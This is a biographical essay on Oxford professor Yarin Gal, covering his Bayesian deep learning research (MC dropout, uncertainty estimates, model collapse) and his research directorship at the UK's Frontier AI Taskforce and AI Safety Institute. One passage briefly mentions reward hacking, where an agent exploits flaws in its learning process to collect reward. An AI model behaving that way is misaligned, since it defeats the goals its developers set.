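# Yarin Gal: from Bayesian deep learning to frontier AI safety in the UK government

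## Who Yarin Gal is and what the government post was

Yarin Gal is a professor of machine learning at the University of Oxford. He works mainly on Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods that treat the inner settings of a neural network as uncertain, so that its predictions include a measure of uncertainty. In September 2023 he became Research Director of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a UK government team set up to test the most capable AI models for dangers to public safety and security. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, and the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, also abbreviated AISI, in February 2025. Gal kept his Oxford post throughout. By July 2026 he was describing himself as an adviser to AISI and a former research director.

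Researchers use the word "safety" for both halves of Gal's career. But building a medical network that signals when its predictions are uncertain is quite different from building a chatbot that refuses to help with a biological weapon, and the skills behind one do not obviously carry over to the other. The dates and job titles alone do not show whether Gal changed his mind about the dangers of AI before he took the government post or simply took up another problem.

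### Education and the Oxford group

Gal took his first degree, in mathematics and computer science, at the Open University of Israel. According to his page at Christ Church, the Oxford college where he now tutors undergraduates, he also spent three years as a software engineer at IDesia Biometrics, writing code and user interfaces for mobile platforms. He then did a master's degree at Oxford under Phil Blunsom and a PhD in the Cambridge machine learning group under Zoubin Ghahramani, a prominent advocate of probabilistic methods. He stayed in Cambridge as a research fellow at St Catharine's College before returning to Oxford.

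On 30 October 2018, Gal announced on his University of Oxford page a new research group, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML), which he still leads. OATML's biography *Yarin Gal* credits him with tools that can tell users when the tools are "guessing at random", and mentions uses in medicine, robotics and astronomy. MIT Technology Review named him one of its European Innovators Under 35 in 2019 for this work. He also co-chairs the AI committee of NASA's Frontier Development Lab and advises the Japanese robotics company Preferred Networks.

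The group had some dealings with government before 2023. Gal, his students Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, and other colleagues estimated how well public measures worked against COVID-19, and in 2021 the two students advised the Cabinet Office on mask-wearing. This work was epidemic statistics, unrelated to the risks of AI.

### How a neural network can be uncertain

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers train it by giving it many examples with known answers and adjusting the weights until its outputs are close to those answers. Its output for a new example is called a prediction. A network that reads lung scans, for instance, might output 0.9 for "tumour" and 0.1 for "no tumour".

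Reading the 0.9 as confidence is often harmless, but it can mislead when the input is unfamiliar. Because the two scores must add up to 1, the network has to divide that total between the two labels even for a scan from a type of machine absent from the training data, or for a photograph of a shoe. It may well give one label 0.99. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether it rests on thousands of similar scans or on a wild extrapolation.

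Bayesian methods start from the observation that many different settings of the weights would have fitted the training data about equally well. Instead of choosing one setting, a Bayesian keeps all of them and gives each a probability. The prediction is then an average over the settings:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the new scan, y the answer, D the training data and w one setting of the weights. The first factor under the integral is the prediction of a network with weights w. The second is the probability of those weights given the data.

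For example, suppose ten networks that all fit the training scans are given a new one. In one case, every network gives a 50 percent chance of a tumour. In another, five give 99 percent and five give 1 percent. The average is 50 percent both times. When all ten give 50 percent, the scan is ambiguous, perhaps because it is blurry, and more scans of the same quality would not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. When the networks give conflicting answers, the training data don't settle which is right, but more data could. This is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that can show a user that a model is working beyond what it has learned.

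Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, measures the difference in bits. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. The ten individual predictions have an average entropy of 1 bit in the first case and about 0.08 bits in the second. Subtracting this average from the total gives the epistemic part, which is zero when the networks agree and about 0.92 bits when they contradict each other.

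Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network, which has millions of weights or more. Gal became known for MC dropout, an approximation that needs little computation. It runs one network many times, switches off a random selection of its units each time, and treats the spread of the answers as the uncertainty.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks too, and they predict the next word of a text. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper of October 2023, explains that such a model starts by predicting at random and improves as it processes millions or billions of documents. The paper lists plausible but wrong answers, stated with high confidence, among the models' limitations. One possible remedy it gives is new methods for teaching a model what it does and does not know, which is close to describing Gal's field. The government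 gave a different reason for the Taskforce, however.

### Frontier AI and the Taskforce

The same discussion paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that are highly capable at many kinds of task, and at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 that mainly meant the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The paper excludes narrow systems, however powerful, and gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example. The threshold rises as the technology improves, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 may not count today. Danger is not part of the definition, but in September 2023 ministers told the UK Parliament that the Taskforce's new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could put public safety and global security at significant risk.

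The taskforce was originally called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the general-purpose systems, trained on very large amounts of data, that are known as foundation models. The government committed an initial £100 million to it in April 2023. On 18 June, ministers named Ian Hogarth as its chair in the UK government announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. To limit conflicts of interest, he agreed to steps including giving up personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. The government based the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, giving the chair delegated authority to make decisions quickly.

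At that stage ministers still presented the money as a way to seize the opportunities of AI as much as to study its risks. The emphasis had moved by 7 September, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report under the new name and Hogarth described the mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier. He said, for example, that a model approaching human ability at writing software could increase threats to cybersecurity, and that a model that becomes better at biology could increase threats to biosecurity. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) also treated the change as a shift of focus.

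Hogarth argued for doing this inside government because the tests need a neutral third party, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". The Taskforce's neutrality was limited because it depended on companies for early access to their models. They had agreed to give it access, but it had no regulator's power to demand it. It also drew on a small pool of people. Some of its researchers had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, and one of its partners, the non-profit ARC Evals, had already tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Taskforce could still offer evaluators with no commercial stake in the result.

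The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose ministers answered to Parliament for it. Its spending was subject to the usual Treasury controls, and Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. When he arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Hogarth tracked progress by the team's combined years of such experience, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September and 150 at the end of October, according to the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Years of experience are a crude measure of what a team can do, but the figures give an idea of how new the team was when Gal took the post.

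The Taskforce soon became the AI Safety Institute, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced on 26 October. Michelle Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the change would give the Taskforce a more permanent structure. The institute opened on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Hogarth stayed on as chair, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

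AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says its three functions are to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. AISI is not a regulator, so it has no power of its own to keep a model off the market, even if it finds the model dangerous. It also does not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

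The body has grown a good deal since. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026) reports that the government abolished its parent department, DSIT, in July 2026 and moved science and innovation to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI's website still placed it within DSIT in late November, so the site does not show which department runs it now.

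### Gal's roles by date

| Name of the body | Period | Gal's position |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | April to September 2023 | None announced |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | 7 September to 2 November 2023 | Research Director |
| AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 to 14 February 2025 | Research Director, one of three from early 2024 |
| AI Security Institute | Since 14 February 2025 | Research Director on AISI's staff page in May 2026; Expert Advisor on Gal's own page in July 2026 |

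Hogarth announced the appointment in the progress report of 7 September 2023, which also made clear that Gal would remain an associate professor at Oxford. Gal's college, Christ Church, called him the Taskforce's first Research Director in *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*.

Gal joined the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, eight weeks before AISI opened, so the common shorthand that he "joined AISI in 2023" is slightly wrong. The mistake is easy to make because AISI treats the two as one organisation and describes itself on the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page as originally called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Gal's own biography mentions a directorship only at the Taskforce, although he plainly held the title at the institute as well.

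Gal soon shared the post. In October 2023 the Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, as another research director, but by February 2024 she was giving more of her time to other projects. On 23 January 2024 Wadham College announced in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) that Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, was joining. Two weeks later, in *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) introduced "our three Research Directors" as Gal, Summerfield and a new recruit, Geoffrey Irving, who had led a Google DeepMind team on keeping very capable AI systems aligned with human intentions. Summerfield was to lead the work on societal impacts. Hogarth did not name an area for Gal, but according to Gal's biography, he founded the Safeguards team, which studies the measures meant to stop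 people from using AI models to cause harm. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May 2024, lists the same three directors.

It is harder to establish when Gal's directorship ended. On 27 August 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for new research directors in *Research Director* (2025), which listed Safeguards as one of three teams a successful candidate might lead. This suggests a vacancy at the head of Gal's old team but does not prove one, since AISI had employed several research directors at once before and was also inviting applicants to propose their own teams. In October 2025 the University of Southampton's *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (2025) described Gal as "from the AI Security Institute", which could describe either a director or an adviser.

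The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Gal then described his role differently. In May 2026 AISI's staff page, *Yarin Gal*, still listed him as Research Director. By July his University of Oxford page gave his role as Expert Advisor and described the directorship as past. In late November 2026 AISI's careers page matched his account, labelling him "Former Research Director".

The most likely explanation is that the staff page was out of date. AISI's website is inconsistent about other people too. In the same week of November, the careers page listed Irving as a former Chief Scientist while the About page still listed him in the job. The May 2026 listing is therefore weak evidence that Gal was still a director that spring. His role changed between May 2024 and July 2026, and by the summer of 2025 if the advertisement did reflect a vacancy. Neither AISI's pages nor Gal's give a date or describe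 what an Expert Advisor does.

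## What safety meant in Gal's earlier work

Before 2023, Gal mostly used "safety" to mean preventing harm from a model's mistakes. In a typical case, a model given data unlike anything in its training produces a wrong answer with high confidence, and a person or machine acts on it. Gal proposed having the model output its uncertainty along with its answer, so that a human or a more cautious program could take over. MC dropout reduced the computation needed for this enough to try it on large networks.

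### How MC dropout works

Engineers already used dropout widely to stop networks from overfitting, or learning the quirks of the training examples instead of the general pattern. For each training example, the software switches off random units in the network by setting their outputs to zero, then adjusts the weights as usual. After training, engineers normally switch every unit back on, scale the weights down to compensate, and take one answer per input.

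Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that this procedure amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. Their argument starts from the posterior, p(w | D), which is the probability of the weights given the data. Statisticians often approximate a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution, q(w), until the two are as close as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

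Gal and Ghahramani built their q by taking a matrix of weights M for each layer and setting randomly chosen columns to zero:

W = M · diag(z), where each z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

A column of zeros cuts one unit off from the next layer. Drawing a random W from q is therefore the same as running the network with dropout. To bring q close to the posterior, one minimises

−∫ q(w) log p(Y | X, w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

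Here X and Y are the training inputs and answers, and p(w) is the prior, the probability of each setting of the weights before any data come in. The integral term is small when the randomly thinned networks fit the training data, and estimating it with one random draw per example gives the usual dropout training loss. The KL term penalises weights that stray from the prior. It works out as approximately a penalty on the squares of the weights, which engineers already add under the name of weight decay. With suitable settings the two objectives are the same, so anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has fitted an approximate posterior without meaning to. (Strictly, it approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives probabilities to whole functions.)

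To use this posterior, one leaves dropout on after training and runs the network T times on the same input. If the answers are ŷ₁ to ŷ_T and each is a single number, the predictive mean and variance are

E[y] ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷ_t

Var[y] ≈ τ⁻¹ + (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − E[y]²

The term τ⁻¹ is the assumed variance of the noise in the data. The rest of the second formula is the ordinary variance of the T answers.

Suppose five passes on input A give 2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.2 and 1.8. Their mean is 2.0 and their variance is 0.08. Five passes on input B give 0.5, 3.9, 2.1, −1.0 and 4.5, which also have a mean of 2.0, but a variance of 4.22. If the assumed noise variance is 0.1, the total variances are 0.18 for A and 4.32 for B, and a rule that sends everything above 1 to a human would send only B. The formulas do not set that threshold, so whoever runs the system has to choose it by weighing the time a person would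 spend against the consequences of an error. The balance is very different in a post office and in a nuclear power plant, two settings that Gal and Ghahramani mention.

A large variance warns that a prediction may be wrong but does not correct it. In one experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on a record of carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them predict levels far beyond the training period. The network with ordinary dropout confidently predicted a senseless value. The same network's prediction was also senseless with MC dropout, but it came with a wide band of uncertainty.

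The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that q will be close to the true posterior. Training finds a good q only among the distributions that come from deleting columns, and even the best of those may be a poor match.

### Missing knowledge and noisy data

The spread of the answers measures epistemic uncertainty. The term τ⁻¹ represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the formula above gives it the same value for every input. This is unrealistic for camera images, since distance is much harder to estimate from a photograph of a featureless wall than from one of a textured street.

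Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, therefore gave the network a second output, σ², its own estimate of the noise for each pixel. In its basic form, the training loss per pixel is

(y − ŷ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for an error but adds a separate penalty. If the prediction is wrong by 4, raising σ² from 1 to 16 cuts the loss from 8 to about 1.9. If it is wrong by only 0.5, the same change raises the loss from about 0.1 to 1.4. The network learns to predict more noise where its errors tend to be large, without needing hand-labeled noise. The total variance is the variance of ŷ over repeated passes plus the average σ².

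Kendall and Gal tested the distinction by training a network to estimate depth from photographs in Make3D, a dataset with 400 training images. They trained it on different shares of those images, then tested it on indoor scenes from another dataset, NYUv2.

| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
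| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

More training data cut the epistemic variance by almost two-thirds and hardly changed the aleatoric variance. The unfamiliar indoor scenes raised only the epistemic variance, as the theory predicts.

When the network fully trained to label objects in street scenes was tested on indoor scenes, its aleatoric measure more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, which fits their depth results better than this one. The epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, so it was still a much stronger sign of unfamiliar data.

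Estimating epistemic uncertainty was also slow. Kendall and Gal's network could process an image in 150 milliseconds, but taking 50 dropout samples often made such a network 50 times slower, so each image would take about 7.5 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 225 metres in that time. Kendall and Gal thought real-time Bayesian tools could have prevented the fatal crash described at the start of their paper, but they left real-time epistemic uncertainty to future research.

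### Osband's objection

In 2016 Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, objected that the spread of dropout's answers need not shrink as the data grow. For example, suppose a network has a single weight and must learn to output 10 from noiseless examples, while dropout switches the weight off in one pass out of five. The best value for the weight is 10, so four passes in five give 10 and the other gives 0. The standard deviation is 4 after ten examples and still 4 after ten million, although exact Bayesian inference would have left almost no uncertainty long before then.

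The flaw matters most in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore. If the uncertainty never falls, the agent keeps exploring what it has already learned.

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accepted much of this. They explained that a network with a fixed dropout rate can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, but it needs those weights to fit the data. They called this a "degeneracy" and wrote that the rate must fall towards zero as data accumulate. Engineers had been choosing the rate by training many networks and comparing them, which takes a lot of computation for a large network and is impossible for an agent whose data keep growing.

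Gal and colleagues solved this by learning the dropout rate along with the weights. The KL term in the training objective pushes the rate towards 0.5, but the objective divides that term by the number of examples, so its effect weakens as the dataset grows. A unit is either on or off, but training needs quantities that change smoothly, so they replaced the on/off switch with a number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0 or 1.

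They tried the method on points scattered around a straight line, with noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimate of the noise approached its true value. The learned dropout rates also fell, as they should, from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, but this is still far from zero for a problem as simple as a straight line.

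Osband's point is best read as showing that fixed-rate dropout doesn't guarantee that uncertainty will shrink as data grows. It can still shrink in practice. Kendall and Gal's depth network had a fixed dropout rate of 0.2, and its epistemic variance fell steeply with more data. That may be enough for a hospital that only needs to rank scans from least to most doubtful, but an agent making a long series of decisions depends more on the actual size of the uncertainty. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer later argued in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many of the most popular methods suit such problems poorly. They proposed training several networks and adding to each one a random network that stays fixed during training, so that some disagreement remains where data are missing.

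### What Gal wrote about risk

Gal gave his fullest early account of safety in his Cambridge PhD thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), and listed it among the thesis's most notable new parts. In the introduction, he counted as AI safety those settings where people hand control to automated systems and a mistake could threaten lives, including medical recommendations, drones, self-driving cars, high-frequency trading and critical infrastructure.

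Gal described his interpretation of safety as "rather different to other interpretations given in the field", which mostly dealt with reinforcement learning. He gave the example of reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward by exploiting a flaw in the learning process. Gal wrote instead about supervised models, which learn from labelled examples to turn an input into an output, and about what happens when that output is wrong.

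In Gal's medical example, a system for detecting cancer in MRI scans is given a scan unlike its training data and makes an unreasonable suggestion. This could sway an expert who would have judged better alone. With a measure of the system's confidence, the expert would know when to distrust it.

His example for cars was a fatal crash that he and Kendall also cited later. An assisted-driving system had failed to distinguish the white side of a trailer from a bright sky. A system that detected its own uncertainty could have alerted the driver to take over.

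In his example with the widest consequences, Gal wrote that trading computers could destabilise whole markets and that one unusual command "could cause a calamity". Developers can sometimes prove in advance that a program with fixed rules will behave as intended, but he saw no way to do this for systems based on machine learning. He suggested passing uncertain cases to a human, or to a slower and more elaborate model.

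*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) developed the car example. In a self-driving car, one software component typically recognises objects, a second predicts how they will move, and a third decides how to drive. Suppose the first is 60 percent sure that an oncoming car is not signalling a turn. If it passes on only "not signalling", the later components plan as though the other car will not turn, whereas passing on the probabilities lets them slow the car down in case it does. McAllister and colleagues wanted every component to accept and pass on uncertainty. They also acknowledged that existing methods for approximating uncertainty could underestimate it, and that errors from several approximations might accumulate.

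The paper also discusses control, but in the sense of a passenger's control over the car. A nervous passenger should be able to ask the car to slow down or give a cyclist more room, within the limits of safety and the law.

Gal's five-year Turing AI Fellowship continued in this direction. The University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow* said he would work on "democratising safe and robust AI" by setting public challenges based on real uses of AI in industry. Researchers would compete on them and develop tools for deploying deep learning responsibly. The university's summary of the project mentions no particular danger.

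None of these texts discusses a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, criminals or terrorists using AI as a weapon, or an AI system escaping human control. The closest example is the market calamity in the thesis, which begins with an error. *Concrete Dropout* touches on hostile behaviour when it lists, among the uses of uncertainty, the detection of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Technical papers are weak evidence of what their authors fear, so Gal may have had wider worries that he left out of them. But the tools he was building address a different problem from misuse, since a model can be both certain and correct when it answers a dangerous question.

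### Model collapse

By 2023 Gal was also writing about large language models. In May, four months before his appointment, he and five colleagues released *The Curse of Recursion*, about what happens when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. They first called the effect "model dementia", but changed the name to "model collapse" after a colleague whose father had had dementia objected, as they explained on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

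The journal version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), appeared after Gal had joined the government. It attributes the effect mainly to rare things dropping out of finite samples. Suppose a word has a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing at each draw, and a model's output supplies 1,000 draws to train its successor. The chance that the word never appears is about 61 percent. If it is missing, a successor that learns only from this sample will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues also proved that when each generation fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, using only a fixed number of samples from the one before, the variance eventually shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

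They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Training it on real text lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. They then had the model write an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. With no original data in the later rounds, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, it rose only slightly. In one run, the ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

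Later research supports the theory but limits when the warning applies. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the same loss of diversity and rare cases in several families of generative models. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), theorists have proved that variance collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replace all the real data at every generation, however large the model. But developers can keep their old data, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that later researchers proposed keeping some human data and adding generated data to it. Developers can therefore avoid the practice that leads to the most severe result, provided they can still tell which data are human.

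The harm was again a loss of reliability, now across the whole supply of online text. Gal and his co-authors expected this loss to favour companies that had collected their data early, and in the journal version they warned that the rare events a model forgets often matter to marginalised groups. They also compared generated text to the output of troll farms, which people set up to mislead search engines and social networks. But model collapse can happen without any bad intent, simply because developers gather text from the web without knowing who or what wrote it.

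## Why Gal moved, and how the appointment was received

Gal does not seem to have published an essay or given an interview about why he joined the Taskforce. He may have explained his decision to colleagues, in a talk, or in a little-noticed social media post. The closest thing to a public explanation is a quotation on a recruitment page, which does not make his reasons clear.

### Gal's own words

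On the AI Security Institute's careers page, Gal describes AISI as "at the centre of the action where true impact can be made" and says he is excited by the opportunities opening up so quickly. The quotation is undated, but it names AISI, which opened eight weeks after his appointment. Unless an editor later updated the name, Gal was already in the job when he gave the quotation, so it may not reflect his reasons for taking the job.

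These words fit a wish for influence best. They would also fit an interest in the research, since the opportunities might be chances to study new models, but Gal doesn't specify them. He expresses no alarm about the technology, but that is weak evidence that he felt none, because employers choose such quotations to attract applicants. For example, Geoffrey Irving says on the same page how motivating he finds it to work with policy experts and civil servants. He doesn't mention there that he joined because he thought safety research was moving too slowly, which he explained at length elsewhere.

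Gal's descriptions of his research somewhat support the idea that the work itself attracted him. On his University of Oxford page, he says his overarching theme is understanding machine learning techniques that people developed by trial and error. His OATML biography mentions a similar interest in theoretical questions that come up when people apply machine learning in the real world. Large language models raise many such questions. The Taskforce could also offer research opportunities that few universities had. According to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, it aimed to let government researchers do safety research that was then possible only in industry, and the AI companies had promised it deep access to their models. Research interest is therefore a plausible motive, but neither of Gal's pages connects it to the move.

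Hogarth wrote the best-known warnings from the time of Gal's appointment, about cyber and biological threats and companies "marking their own homework". They appear in the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report, which he wrote in the first person. Christ Church, Oxford, reprinted them in its notice of the appointment and introduced them as the mission for "Yarin and his new team", so a hurried reader could easily mistake them for Gal's views.

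Hogarth also wrote that his researchers had entered public service because it offered "the opportunity to fundamentally alter society's approach" to frontier risks. Gal may have agreed, but Hogarth was also using the report to recruit, and a chair's praise for a whole team is poor evidence about any one member. By August 2025 Gal himself was calling the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, a "massive challenge" in Christ Church's *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025). That was nearly two years after his appointment, so he could have formed the view on the job.

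### Colleagues who explained their moves

Irving's account, *Why I joined AISI*, is much fuller. In it, he gave two main reasons for leaving industry, where he had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

His first reason was that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing technical approach to safety, he wrote, still had to reach important conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could be confident in it. He expected researchers to find good solutions if they had enough time, but market forces constantly pushed AI companies to favour speed over caution, even though most of their employees and leaders meant well. He thought governments could help by bringing risks into the open and helping companies coordinate on safer actions. In an interview for TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, he said that without enough progress on safety he needed to work on coordination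 instead.

The second reason was that he expected to have more impact at AISI. All safety work was short of staff, but he thought the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, particularly among senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. He also said the move was a personal relief, because safety research inside an AI company can speed up AI progress as well as make AI safer. This had made him uneasy, although he thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases.

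About two years after starting at AISI, as he prepared to leave for family reasons, Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that his reasons for joining still held. When he left DeepMind, though, he had seen the move as setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed most of the research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company. He now called this "a bad take" and thought independent researchers could do much more than he had realised.

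Gal's reasons for moving can't be inferred from Irving's. Gal came from a university, so he had no job at an AI company to feel uneasy about. He also founded a technical research team in government, whereas Irving had expected to give up technical research for policy advice. Gal may have shared Irving's worry about slow progress, but only Irving is on record as having it.

Other colleagues had different reasons for joining. Jade Leung took a large pay cut in October 2023 when she left OpenAI to become AISI's chief technology officer. In TIME's *Jade Leung*, she said that a body that represents the public, outside the companies that build the models, should decide how to govern AI. Advising the Taskforce was a natural continuation for David Krueger, the Cambridge researcher whom Hogarth introduced alongside Gal. He wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that he went into AI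 because he was concerned about its effects on society, particularly existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

The post could also be seen as a continuation of Gal's work on Bayesian deep learning, based on an argument by Maike Osborne, who founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof Maike Osborne*, Osborne complains that people make important decisions about AI on the basis of single benchmark scores, without knowing how uncertain those scores are or when they stop being valid. Osborne considers applying Bayesian inference to AI systems one of the more tractable ways for a machine learning researcher to contribute to existential safety. For example, if a model fails to help a tester with a dangerous task in twenty attempts, a government would want to know how likely it is to succeed on the twenty-first, or with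 a more skilful tester. Gal's expertise would plainly be useful here, but he doesn't seem to have given this as a reason for taking the post.

Gal's terms also make it harder to infer a strong motive, because he kept his position at Oxford, while Leung gave up much of her pay and Irving left DeepMind. A professor with only mild worries about frontier AI could sensibly have accepted the same offer.

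### The statement on extinction risk

In May 2023, four months before the appointment, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about other things could sign it, and wanted to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

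Several other people connected to Gal also signed, including Hogarth, Krueger, Irving and Leung. Sebastian Farquhar and Clare Lyle, whom Gal's department page lists among his past students, signed while they were research scientists at Google DeepMind.

Gal's name was not among those visible on the statement's website in October 2024, but the list stopped at a "Show More" button, so he may have been further down. He could also have signed later, since anyone could still apply to sign. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the UN who did sign, is a different person.

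Even if Gal never signed the statement, that would be weak evidence about his views. He might not have seen it in time, he might avoid open letters, or he might have thought frontier AI dangerous without wanting to put extinction first. As a rough illustration, suppose that 50 out of 100 machine learning professors agree with the statement, that one in ten of those who agree signs it, and that nobody else does. Then 45 of the 95 who don't sign still agree with it, so learning that a professor has not signed lowers the chance of agreement only from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

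The drop is larger if more of those who agree sign. If half of them do, the chance falls to 33 percent. Gal had students and future colleagues who signed, so he was probably more likely than most professors to hear of the statement. A missing signature would therefore be slightly stronger evidence that he disagreed, but it would not establish that he did. His students' signatures don't show that he agreed either, since students often differ from their supervisors about questions outside their joint research.

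### The announcement and the press

The government presented Gal as a prized scientific recruit. In his report, Hogarth described him in two sentences, naming his Oxford group and calling him "a globally recognised leader in Machine Learning". Gal's entry mentioned no work on safety, although Krueger's, directly below, mentioned research on AI alignment.

This emphasis suited Hogarth's argument. Just before introducing the two academics, he quoted former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth argued that this had to change if society was to cope with the pace of progress. Appointing a well-known professor helped show that the government could recruit the expertise it lacked, whatever the professor's views on extinction risk.

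Christ Church added background on Bayesian deep learning and the award from MIT Technology Review, but did not quote Gal. The trade press focused more on the Taskforce's new advisory board, whose members included Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described the seven board members and gave Gal and Krueger one sentence. IT Brief UK's *AI Taskforce gathers momentum to advise UK government* (2023) named Gal as the first research director, and BusinessCloud reported that he and Krueger would build a team to investigate risks "such as cyber-attacks". UKTN did not mention Gal, but quoted Bengio, who said there had been far too little investment in protecting the public.

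Someone also reposted the Frontier AI Taskforce's report on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss catastrophic risks from AI. The repost suggests that someone there thought the Taskforce was important, but it does not show what the forum's members thought of Gal.

### Criticism of the focus on future risks

Some people at Gal's university were sceptical of the attention to distant dangers. After Rishi Sunak's speech on AI safety on 26 October 2023, Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, doubted that anyone could gain much by thinking far ahead about AI. He argued that extrapolation often produces results no better than random ones (University of Oxford, *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, 2023).

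Gal's experiment with carbon dioxide levels had shown how badly a neural network can extrapolate, so he would have had some sympathy with the premise. But the premise undermines confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. It is also a weaker objection to testing existing models, which was a large part of the Taskforce's job. It applies more directly to the Taskforce's partnership with ARC Evals, which was meant to assess risks "just beyond the frontier".

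Another complaint was that concern about future risks could crowd out attention to present ones. The University of Oxford's *Risks, regulation* summarised the message of an Oxford Internet Institute conference that autumn on the UK's role in AI: AI poses risks in the future "but we must not ignore the risks of today". Computer Weekly noted that the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce in the same week as Gal's appointment, to campaign for laws protecting workers. In May the Labour MP Mick Whitley had introduced a bill based on principles that did not depend on forecasts about future models: workers should be free from discrimination, have a say in decisions that affect them, and know how their employers use their data.

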